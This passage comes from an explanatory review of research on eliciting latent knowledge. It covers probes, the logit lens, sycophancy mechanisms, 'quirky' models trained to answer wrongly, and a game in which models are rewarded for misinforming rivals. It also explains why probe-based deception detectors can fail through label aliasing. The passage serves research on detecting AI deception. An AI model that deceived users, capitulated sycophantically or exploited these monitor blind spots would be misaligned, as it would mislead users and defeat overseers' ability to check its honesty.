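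A comparison with prompting supports the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues put worked examples from the same question set in LLaMA's prompt, the combined score reached 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering with a similar amount of data. Using both gave 51.4%. LLaMA evidently repeated some misconceptions because the prompt didn't call for a careful answer.

Finding the directions took few labels, and Li and colleagues mention using as few as 40 samples. However, these labels are hard to produce, because they are correct answers to questions chosen because people get them wrong. The same directions improved multiple-choice accuracy on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 points, so they carried over only weakly to ordinary facts.

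### Correct answers in the early layers

A language model ends its computation by converting the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next token. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there, without fitting a probe. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) argue in *Overthinking the Truth* that its results are stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it reads the activations along directions the model uses to produce its output.

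They gave models prompts with up to 40 worked examples, all labelled wrongly in a consistent way. In one task, every vegetable might be labelled "sport". GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with 40 such examples than with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it also became about twice as likely to choose the label that the false pattern predicted, so it was imitating the examples and not just getting confused. The misleading prefixes used with CCS had not shown which of these was happening.

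In the early layers, GPT-J's predictions were about equally accurate whether the examples in the prompt were right or wrong. On nearly every dataset, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14, and accuracy then fell when the examples were wrong. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy with wrong examples from 37.4% to 47.7%. It lowered accuracy with right examples only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%.

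Halawi and colleagues traced part of the decline to late attention heads that copy labels from earlier examples. When the new item is "beet", such a head attends to the label that followed "tomato" and "garlic" and makes that label more probable. Removing five of these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between correct and misleading prompts across 14 datasets that weren't used to select the heads.

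This resembles the two-headed picture. An earlier stage favours the label that fits the ordinary meaning of the words, and a later one predicts what the prompt's writer would put next. The early answer depended on what the labels meant. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" for a set of film reviews, stopping the model early no longer did better than chance.

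But the effect was much weaker in two other models. Stopping early gained 2.7 points for GPT2-XL and less than 1 for GPT-NeoX. It also helped on many datasets when the examples were correct, so the late layers can reduce accuracy for reasons other than incorrect examples. The coexistence claim requires GPT-J to still have the correct label when it produces the wrong one, and the experiment did not establish this. The correct label may have been a first guess that later layers overwrote.

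### A user's opinion arrives before the answer

Sycophancy gives the instrumental model a more realistic target than a list of mislabelled vegetables, because the user states an opinion and the model repeats it. Researchers who looked inside chat models did not find the same sequence here, in which the correct answer appears first and the user's answer then replaces it.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions the models might have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often they abandoned a correct answer.

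Wang and colleagues used the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B and found that neither the correct answer nor the user's answer was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. When the prompt contained no opinion, the correct answer pulled ahead in layers 16 to 19. When it contained the user's opinion, the user's answer pulled ahead over the same layers, and the correct answer never gained a strong lead. Sycophancy fell by 36% when they copied activations from the run without an opinion into the run with one. But they copied them at layer 32, the last layer, where the activations are already close to being an answer, so the experiment reveals little about how the opinion took effect.

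In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own, even when they rearranged the choices. On Llama 3.1 8B, at least one wrong opinion changed the model's answer to 32.8% of these questions.

They then copied activations from the run without an opinion into the run with one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the opinion's effect this undid. Suppose the correct answer scores 3 points above the user's answer without the opinion and 2 points below it with the opinion. If copying one layer's activations puts the correct answer 0.5 points ahead, it has undone 2.5 of the 5 points, or half the effect.

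Copying activations began to undo the opinion's effect at around layer 12, although no answer stood out under the logit lens until layer 17. To check that the opinion caused this early effect, Chen and colleagues also changed the correct letter without adding an opinion, by swapping the letters of two choices. Copying activations into that run had almost no effect before layer 17. So several layers before the model has chosen an answer, the opinion has already reached the position where the model will produce it.

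A few early attention heads carry the user's opinion. Replacing the outputs of four of them with their outputs from the run without an opinion reduced sycophancy from 100% to 13.5% on questions where the opinion had always swayed the model. Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described the wrong answer instead of naming it, for example by describing hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element. These heads seem to pass on a reference to the user's choice, which later heads use to retrieve the answer.

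Chen and colleagues fitted probes to both groups. In runs with an opinion, the early attention heads strongly encoded the user's answer but not the correct one. The later heads encoded the user's answer in these runs and the correct answer in runs without an opinion. So the opinion changed which answer the model retrieved, rather than causing it to replace a correct answer it had already retrieved.

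The successful intervention restored the usual outputs of four attention heads. Those heads hadn't been holding the correct answer, so the intervention worked by removing the opinion, after which the model looked up the answer as it normally would. The model had the knowledge throughout, as one would expect of a shared world model, but the probes found no sign that it had already worked out an honest answer alongside the sycophantic one. They read only selected attention heads at the last token, so a correct answer could exist elsewhere. If there usually isn't one, that would help explain why probes fitted to ordinary facts transferred so poorly to sycophantic replies.

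Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise changed a model's rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 points. If the model were treating the user's opinion as evidence, as it may have done with the Stanford physicist's, a professor's opinion should count for more than a beginner's. Wording the opinion as "I believe" rather than "They believe" made more difference, producing 13.6% more sycophancy on average. The models may simply be bad at judging evidence, but this looks more like deference to the person in the conversation.

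Chat training seems to strengthen the deference. Chen and colleagues found most of the same early attention heads in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but the ten with the strongest effect in the chat version had less than half that effect in the base version. The attention heads that retrieve answers were almost unchanged.

### When the correct answer comes first

A user can also question a correct answer without suggesting another, by asking "Are you sure?" Chen and colleagues found that a largely different set of attention heads then became important. While the model was switching to a wrong answer, several of these heads strongly encoded the original correct one, apparently to suppress it.

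In this case the model has the correct answer when it outputs a different one. But it had written the correct answer earlier in the conversation, so the attention heads might be tracking its earlier statement rather than the truth. To find out which, researchers could start from a wrong first answer and check whether the same heads encode that answer after the user's challenge.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps show a worse answer replacing a better one. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) gave four of these models school science questions at the end of conversations that put emotional pressure on them to agree with the user. He first checked that each model usually answered the questions correctly without the pressure. In one conversation, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggested that tidal waves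 and sedimentation occur at the boundaries between tectonic plates. The correct choice was earthquakes and volcanoes.

After each sentence of the model's reasoning, Duszenko measured the logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer. This was 5.4 until the fifth sentence, in which the model mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's suggestion, and then fell to −2.4. If the logarithm is natural, the odds went from about 220 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to about 11 to 1 against it.

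To find which sentences led to sycophantic answers, Duszenko had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. In 87% of the sycophantic cases from one model, at least one sentence changed the share of correct conclusions by 50 percentage points or more. Sycophancy built up during the reasoning and wasn't settled by the prompt alone.

These models did favour the correct answer, but only before they switched to another one. A single head that answers from everything written so far would also switch, because a sentence about the user's loss changes its input. The switch is also visible in the written reasoning, so a monitor may not need a reporter to notice it.

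### Guessing an author's gender

In another kind of test, the model had to infer the user's gender. Researchers in 2026 gave 400 blog posts by writers of known gender to Qwen 2.5 32B and required it to answer "male" or "female" after reasoning about the text. It was wrong 29% of the time. They then sampled 16 answers per post and kept 34 responses that argued persuasively for the wrong gender. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, identified the true gender in 74% of these cases.

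This large gap doesn't show that the probe is more accurate than the output overall, because the researchers selected all 34 responses for being wrong, which meant the output's accuracy had to be zero. If a probe and an output were each right 74% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the probe would still be right in 74% of the cases where the output was wrong. A fair comparison also needs the cases where the output was right and the probe wrong.

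The sample is also small. If the probe was right in 25 of the 34 cases, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 57% to 85%. The researchers trained the probe on the authors' true genders, so it may have learned to combine stylistic clues that the model represents but never turns into a judgement. The experiment is good evidence that the activations contain information about gender that the stated answer doesn't use, but much weaker evidence that the model had reached the right conclusion before arguing for the wrong one.

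### Calibration and differing competence

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this problem more generally by looking at how confident the probe and the output were when they disagreed. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both small and old by now, and sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

- *confabulation*, where the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure
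- *heterogeneity*, where the probe does better on some questions and the output on others
- "deception", where the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong

Liu and colleagues follow earlier papers in using the last label, and they don't claim that the models intended to deceive anyone. Of the three labels, only this one describes what looks like a model holding a firm answer and giving a different one.

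In confabulation, the probe and the output differ mainly in calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. On 100 obscure questions, for example, the output might be 95% confident but right only 50 times, while the probe is 55% confident and right 55 times. The probe would be more accurate and much better calibrated, but it wouldn't provide a reliable answer that is missing from the output.

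The probe and the output disagreed mostly when at least one of them had low confidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and SciQ, a set of science questions, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in per cent. The combined answer is a weighted average of the probe's and the output's probabilities.

| Question set | Output | Probe | Combined |
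|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

On SciQ, combining the probe with the model's output improved on the probe alone by nearly 2 points, so each seems to use information that the other misses. If the probe had captured everything the model knew and the output had misreported it, adding the output should have made the answers worse or left them unchanged.

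CREAK, a set of true and false claims, is the exception. Confident contradictions were common there, and the probe beat the output by over 20 points. But the output was no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues tried only one prompt format in each experiment. They thought a better prompt would probably change the result, particularly on CREAK.

The probe also had an advantage over the model's output because it was trained on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. Fine-tuning may have brought out knowledge that the model already had but wasn't using, so these results don't prove that the knowledge was missing. They do mean that a probe's lead over the output of a model that wasn't fine-tuned comes partly from the labels.

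Uncertainty may also explain some sycophancy. Qi (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, tested how readily four models gave way to conflicting evidence about 12 health-science claims. The models varied a good deal, but none moved much towards clearly false claims. In the two open models, giving way was associated with internal uncertainty, though on a different measure in each. This is a correlation across a dozen claims, but it offers an alternative to the idea that a model holds a firm answer and hides it to please the user.

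### Facts that a model can recognise but not produce

Even a firm and correct internal answer may be unrelated to what people expect. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) paired correct answers to a question with plausible wrong ones, and measured how much a model knows by the share of pairs in which a score ranks the correct answer higher. This share works much like an AUROC for a single question. A model has *hidden knowledge* if a score based on its activations does better than every score based on its output probabilities.

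Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
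| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. The probe gave its highest score to "Volvo Buses", which didn't appear once in 1,000 sampled answers. But a probe cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected every answer on the list.

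The probe beat the best output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For about 9% of questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one.

Gemma likely output "BMW" because it associates "B58" more strongly with BMW than with buses, and it writes its answer one token at a time. Nothing suggests that it was predicting a mistaken person. Simply asking a model whether a proposed answer was true also revealed part of the knowledge. In every case, this worked better than using the probability of writing the answer, and it accounts for Llama's small gap.

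Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mostly on questions that the model already answered correctly, and it still helped on questions where the output failed, which is encouraging for reporters that take little work to build. But a probe that scores candidate answers needs a source for them. When it chose among 1,000 answers sampled from the model, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if someone had added the correct answer to the list whenever it was missing.

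### Telling these cases apart

Two checks would help to distinguish a model that has an honest answer but outputs a predicted human one from a model that fails to retrieve the answer or makes a badly calibrated guess. The first is to change what the user believes while keeping the facts the same, and see *whether the wrong output follows the human answer*. If the correct choice is D and the user's opinion changes from B to C, an instrumental head should move the output from B to C, while an intended head should stay at D. When a model confuses a bus with an engine, there is no such opinion for its output to follow.

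The other question is whether changing the internal answer changes the output, which activation patching can test. If the output stays the same, the probe may be reading a separate honest answer, or a stored fact that the model doesn't use when answering, or the probe may have computed the answer itself.

| Case | Wrong output follows a human answer? | Changing the internal answer changes the output? |
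|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (Li and colleagues) | Probably, given how the questions were chosen | Partly, but with one shift for all questions |
| Mislabelled examples (Halawi and colleagues) | Yes, the pattern in the prompt | Unknown; removing the copying attention heads helps |
| Stated opinions (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | No separate correct answer found to change |
| Author's gender | Unknown | Unknown |
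| Calibration (Liu and colleagues) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hidden facts (Gekhman and colleagues) | No sign of it | Unknown |

The evidence on the first check is strongest when the prompt contains the human answer, and in those cases the correct answer either formed earlier and faded or never formed. The misconceptions in TruthfulQA are closer to the original worry, because the model has to supply the popular error from its own knowledge of people. Nobody has yet combined both checks on such questions by changing whose misconception the model should expect and then replacing its internal answer to that question. The models whose layers these researchers traced are also small, with at most 20 billion parameters, and larger models may keep the two answers more separate.

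## Models trained to know one answer and give another

When an ordinary model gives a wrong answer, researchers often can't tell whether it is predicting someone's mistake or, if so, whose. Some researchers therefore train a model to give correct answers in one context and particular wrong answers in another. They then know both the true answer to each question and the wrong answer the model was trained to give, and can check which one a probe's output matches.

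### The same question under two names

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) introduced twelve sets of questions and a matching family of "quirky" models. They fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob".

The errors follow a rule, so the model learns to give a specific wrong answer instead of a random one. In an invented example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum. The model should then accept 23 + 14 = 37 and reject 23 + 14 = 47 under Alice's name, and do the reverse under Bob's. A probe that accepts 37 under both names is tracking the truth, while one that switches to 47 under Bob's name is tracking the model's output.

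Changing the name changes the expected answer but not the facts. Few studies of ordinary models have managed to do this. Bob's answer represents the mistaken human label.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The correct answer and the model's output are the same on Alice's prompts, so a probe trained on them could have learned to track either one. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the AUROC were 0.95 for Alice and 0.35 for Bob, the gap would be 0.60, and the probe would reach about 0.88 on Bob's prompts.

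The best method recovered 75% of the gap when probes were tested on questions harder than any in their training data. In the same example, that is an AUROC of 0.80. This test is closer to how someone would use a reporter, which is to label the questions that people can check and rely on the reporter for the rest.

This is some of the most direct evidence that an honest reporter already exists inside the model. The probes were trained on cases in which the model answered truthfully, yet their outputs still mostly disagreed with the model's answers when those were wrong. But Mallen and colleagues could measure the 75% only because they knew the answers to the hard questions too. The result supports using such a probe on uncheckable questions only if those questions resemble the hard ones in the test.

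A second method looks for cases in which the model's internal processing differs from its processing on trusted examples. It flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95, but it isn't meant to recover the right answer, so its users would still need another source for that.

### Middle layers and late layers

Probes on the middle layers usually gave the correct answer whatever the model went on to output, but probes on later layers sometimes gave the model's output instead. The labels were the same at every layer, so the difference must come from the activations.

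One explanation is that the model works out the correct answer first and then converts it into the answer that the name in the prompt calls for. Near the end of the network, the answer it is about to give would then be the stronger signal. GPT-J's early predictions changed in a similar way when its prompt contained mislabelled examples, but that experiment didn't establish whether the model retained the correct label. The quirky models did retain it in Bob's contexts. Probes that Mallen and colleagues fitted there with correct labels recovered the models' knowledge nearly as well as probes did in Alice's contexts.

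### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the ambiguity in the training labels with a small game. Each prompt sets a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the flag's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

The model replies with one letter, using a code given in the prompt, such as K for 1 and L for 0. The code changes from trial to trial so that a probe can't succeed by detecting a fixed letter.

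| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns match on every ally trial. If one researcher uses these trials to fit a probe for the secret bit and another uses them to fit a probe for the expected answer, both give the fitting procedure the same activations and labels, so they get the same probe. This is perfect aliasing, with the expected answer in place of the human one.

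On rival trials, the true answer and the expected answer are opposites, so a probe that follows the truth should rank these trials correctly and one that follows the expected answer should rank them backwards. Nothing in the ally trials indicates which will happen.

### Why the two scores add up to one

Suppose a probe scores two rival trials with bit 1 at 0.2 and 0.6, and two with bit 0 at 0.5 and 0.9. The bit-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four pairs (0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC for the truth is 0.25.

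Now judge the same four scores as a test for the expected answer. On rival trials, the expected answer is 1 when the bit is 0, so the other member of each pair should score higher. It does in three of the four pairs, which gives 0.75. Every pair that the probe ranks correctly on one reading it ranks incorrectly on the other, and a tie counts as half a success for both. Therefore, on rival trials,

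AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

This follows from the labels alone, so it would hold for any model. Jayabahu measured it in 751 combinations of configuration and layer only to check that the code worked.

The equation implies that a truth probe scoring 0.1 on a deceptive model scores 0.9 as a probe for the expected answer. It might have been a probe for that answer from the start, so the low score may not be evidence that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

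### From 0.006 to 1.000

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with a reward scheme that gave it 1 point for telling an ally the truth and took away 1 for misinforming one. With a rival, it gained 1.5 points for a false answer and lost 2 for a true one. After training, it told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time and misinformed rivals every time.

At the last layer, a probe fitted only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on new rival trials across three training runs. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 in every run. The table includes some of the other models, all at the last layer.

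| Model | Rivals misinformed | Fitted on allies | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, told to deceive in the prompt | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, another rewarded run | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

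The models in the last two rows hadn't learned the game properly. This Llama told every rival that the bit was 1, and Mistral told every rival that it was 0, so each misinformed about half of them by chance. Because their answers to rivals contained no information about the bit, a probe that read only the upcoming answer would have scored about 0.5 on these trials. The probes that scored 0.815 and 0.969 must therefore have picked up some of the truth as well. Under aliasing, either outcome is possible, depending on the model.

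Reversing the first probe's score for rivals fixes it in the game, where the prompt identifies the rivals. To use the same fix in a deception monitor, a researcher would already have to know when the model was deceiving someone.

The probe fitted on both kinds of trial doesn't make this reversal itself. If it used only the expected answer and the user's role, its score would have to rise with the answer for allies and fall with it for rivals, but a weighted sum gives the answer the same weight in both cases. The activations must therefore contain something more, such as the bit itself. At layer 32 of Gemma, the directions of the two probes were about 57° apart, rather than the 180° a simple reversal would give. So truth and the expected answer can be read separately from one network, at least in this game.

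As in the quirky models, the probes fail in the later layers. Among the models whose ally-fitted probe ended up reversed, each one whose layers Jayabahu plotted in the main comparison had an earlier layer where the same kind of probe ranked rival trials perfectly. But in Llama this was true only at layers 10 to 13 of 32, and at layers 18 to 21 the probe scored 0.000. Reading the middle layers is reasonable advice, but a researcher with only ally trials could not tell which middle layers to avoid.

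Another experiment shows that a probe can classify ally trials perfectly and still fail on rival trials. Jayabahu took a copy of Llama that had not been through the reward training and gave it fifteen different instructions about how to treat rivals. One probe was fitted to ally trials under the standard instruction, and another to ally trials under the strictest. Under the strictest instruction, both probes classified every new ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the first had an AUROC of 0.986 and the second 0.080.

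### A fact that was already in the prompt

The prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may reach its AUROC of 1.000 simply by reading a copy of those words that the model has carried through to its last layer. In Gemma, the probe could already read the bit perfectly by layer 4. Jayabahu considers this possibility the most important limitation of the result.

The difference matters because, if a prompt misstated the flag's value, a probe that read the copy would repeat the mistake even if the model had better evidence.

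Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to work out the bit. One prompt states that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. Other prompts use "more than" or swap the quantities, so a probe can't get the bit from the quantities or the rule alone. In Gemma, which was told to deceive rivals but not trained to, probes could read both by layer 8. The probe for the bit stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, so it was not simply reading a word copied from the prompt.

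But this version of Gemma misinformed only 54.5% of rivals and answered only 73.3% of allies correctly. All three attempts to train a model with rewards on the inferred bit failed. No model yet deceives reliably about something it has worked out while a probe recovers the truth in this way.

A probe fitted on stated bits also transferred poorly to inferred bits in the reward-trained Gemma, where Jayabahu found scores as low as 0.282. A new probe fitted on inferred bits reached 1.000, so the truth was still readable, which is consistent with the coexistence claim. The result counts more against the claim that a reporter is easy to build, because a researcher who fitted one to facts stated in the prompt would have got backwards rankings on facts the model had to derive.

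Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, avoided the copying problem differently. They trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, and kept the word out of both the prompts and the training data. They recovered the word by reading the model's internals, using the logit lens among other methods. However, they could also recover it without looking inside the model, and one fixed word is much less to recover than the answers to many different questions.

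In Jayabahu's main comparison, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial also had more training data, about 700 examples compared with 350 for the other probe, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. The labelled rival trials probably matter more than the number of examples, but they are also harder to obtain. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught misleading anyone has no such trials to train a probe on.

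### Readable, but perhaps unused

To test whether Gemma uses the information the probes read, Jayabahu pushed its activations along each probe's direction and counted how often it then gave rivals the true answer.

In the reward-trained Gemma, pushing along the better truth probe's direction produced at most 2 true answers in 1,000, even when the push was larger than a typical activation. Pushes had more effect on the Gemma that had only been told to deceive. When the bit was 1, its share of true answers ranged from 36.5% to 52.4% under pushes along the better probe's direction at layer 32. Under pushes along the ally-fitted direction, which read the truth less well, the share ranged from 16.1% to 92.9%.

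This would make sense if the ally-fitted direction partly encodes the upcoming answer. But the push was the same on every trial, so it may only have made the model more likely to answer "1", which counts as honest when the bit is 1.

Removing a direction hardly changed Gemma's behaviour, but this result is inconclusive because a newly fitted probe still recovered the bit perfectly from what remained. Use is again the least supported of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for a belief.

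### When people write the labels

Questions that people answer correctly resemble ally trials, and those they get wrong resemble rival trials. If a question has only two possible answers, a wrong human answer is the opposite of the truth, so the equation for the two AUROCs also applies here.

The problem would also be harder to notice than in the game. There, the rival trials form a separate group, and a score of 0.006 is conspicuous. Human mistakes lie scattered among correct answers, and no word in the prompt marks them. Suppose people misjudge 10% of true statements and 10% of false ones, and a probe reads nothing but the human answer. Its AUROC for truth over the whole set is

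0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.90.

The first term covers pairs where people judge both sides correctly, and the second gives half credit for ties. Most researchers would call 0.90 a good score for a truth probe, but this probe would be wrong on every question where anyone needed it.

The equivalent of fitting on both kinds of trial is to add correct labels on questions that many people get wrong. TruthfulQA offers such labels, which help distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for what an ordinary person would say. They can't distinguish it from a probe for what an expert would say, because the expert would give the correct answer every time. Similarly, the human simulator can shift from predicting what an onlooker would conclude to predicting what a more careful checker would. In the quirky models, Alice is likewise right on both easy and hard questions, so a probe for "what Alice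 would answer" would pass every test that a probe for truth would.

A probe fitted to human labels may still track the truth. Probes in the middle layers of the quirky models usually did, even though they were trained on labels as ambiguous as Jayabahu's.

### Did training put both answers there?

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers built in the result. Mallen and colleagues trained their models to give the truth under one name and an error under the other, so the networks had to contain whatever was needed for both. In Jayabahu's game, a model can't reliably tell rivals the opposite of the bit unless it uses the bit. Finding two answers in such a network is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show how often ordinary training, without the two names or the two kinds of user, would produce a similar network.

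The objection is right about frequency, but training on both contexts guarantees only that the model can find the truth when the prompt names Alice. Whether it also does so when the prompt names Bob depends on his error. If Bob adds one to the first digit, the easiest way to get his answer is to compute the correct sum first. If Bob instead accepted any equation whose last digit was even, the model could imitate him without computing the sum, and a probe that still found the correct sum would have found something training didn't require.

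The usual reply is that quirky models test a method. They can show whether a probe fitted on easy, truthful cases finds an honest readout when the network has one, even if they can't show how many ordinary networks have one. In the earlier likelihood calculation, a probe that corrected a shared human mistake raised someone's confidence that a network had both heads from 20% to 56%, and a failed probe would have lowered it to 12%. Suppose work on quirky models raised the probe's chance of success in a network with both heads from 0.50 to 0.75. Success would then raise that person's confidence to about 65%, and failure would lower it to about 6%. Both outcomes would be more informative, but the starting 20% would still be a guess.

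The reply assumes that a method works about as well on an honest readout that arises by itself as on one that fine-tuning produced or strengthened. It may work less well on the first kind. Popular misconceptions follow no single rule, whereas a quirky model's errors all follow a rule and a single name determines which answer it gives. Mallen and colleagues also recognised that fine-tuning might overwrite the circuitry a model would naturally use. Fine-tuning could therefore make the truth either easier or harder to read than it is in an ordinary model.

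Later work sometimes overlooks this condition. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the quirky models as evidence that linear probes can recover correct answers when a model's outputs are wrong, which is true of those models. *MechELK* (2026) uses them as a benchmark and describes them as models trained to give incorrect answers while retaining latent knowledge of the correct ones. Such a benchmark needs to establish that the models retain this knowledge, because fine-tuning could remove it.

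### Training may also remove the knowledge

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that researchers fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user had a certain name. They think the model has probably learned a conditioned response and isn't trying to make that user believe anything. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without thinking about what its owner will believe.

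A reporter that recovers the correct sum is useful for eliciting knowledge whether or not the model intended to mislead anyone. But a model trained to give a wrong answer could do so without computing the correct one, in which case the reporter would have nothing to recover.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) studied seven existing families of openly available models that researchers had trained to hide something, looking for evidence that the models still held the beliefs they contradicted. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might still represent it as blue, but it might now represent it as green, or have learned only to repeat the claim. For most of the models, they found only limited evidence of the contradicted belief. If a model doesn't hold that belief, a probe that fails to find it may have missed nothing, and a probe that appears to succeed may have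 detected something other than a belief.

They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One treats every user as female. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine forms. When asked whether the user is male or female, it answers that it has no information, but its reasoning states that she is female. The feminine forms are evidence that the model uses its belief when it answers other questions. Jayabahu's steering experiments couldn't provide such evidence.

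Lie detectors did much worse on these models than on the corresponding base models prompted to lie. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on the prompted lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models, where 0.50 is chance. These results are not directly comparable to the 89% from quirky models, because the detectors look for lying instead of the answer to a question. Still, a probe that transfers from Alice to Bob on the same kind of question has to generalise much less than a detector that has to recognise an unfamiliar secret.

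Aliasing may explain part of the fall, although Jayabahu doesn't claim that it caused any other study's results. Researchers often fit a lie detector by telling a model to be honest in one set of prompts and deceptive in another. If the model always obeys, "the prompt asked for a lie" and "the model lied" are the same label. In a matched design, the share of rival trials on which the two labels agree is

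½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive].

Llama 3.1 8B lied in 11.8% of rival trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so it followed its instructions about 78.5% of the time, averaged across the two. Gemma and Qwen always followed both instructions, so no check on their data could have distinguished a lie detector from an instruction detector. A model that has learned to lie in training needs no instruction to lie, so an instruction detector would have nothing to detect.

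A judge that read the written reasoning did much better than the other detectors, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Part of that advantage arose because Cooney and colleagues kept only models whose reasoning made the belief legible. They note that every test of this kind is at least partly circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires some way of detecting the lie. The tests can therefore include only trained models whose beliefs people could already read by some other means, which excludes the models for which people would most need a reporter.

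## What it takes in practice to get honest answers out

A fair test of the claim that it takes little to get an honest reporter out of a model counts what researchers have to add before the model answers honestly. Probes add little, but they mostly score statements that someone else has written. Since 2023, researchers have also tried to make the model itself answer honestly or judge its own answers, using anything from an extra sentence in the prompt to a full round of fine-tuning. The most important test of each method is whether it works on cases for which nobody supplied the right answer.

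### Learning from a teacher that makes mistakes

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues studied *weak-to-strong generalisation*. A small model, the teacher, learns a task and labels new examples, getting some of them wrong. A larger model, the student, then trains on those labels. The teacher stands in for people, and the student for an AI that knows more than they do. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) recount in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that the student corrected some of its teacher's mistakes without seeing the right answers but copied others.

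The outcome depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. If it mislabels 20% of questions at random, nothing in a question indicates that its label is wrong, so even a student that tries to predict the teacher's labels will give the correct answer. If the teacher is always fooled in the same way, its errors follow a rule, and the labels reward a student for learning that rule. Harris and colleagues give sycophancy as an example of a simple, undesirable habit that feedback can reward in this way.

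Burns and his co-authors also found that the student recovered more of the truth if it first trained on unlabelled text related to the task. Harris and colleagues take this as evidence that the student already has the right concept and can correct the teacher more easily when that concept is prominent.

### Labels that a model makes for itself

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works without a teacher, called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). A pretrained model labels a set of claims as true or false, then trains on its own labels. The search for labels usually starts from eight random ones and adds or revises one at a time to find a set that is *mutually predictable*, meaning that the model can predict each label from all the others.

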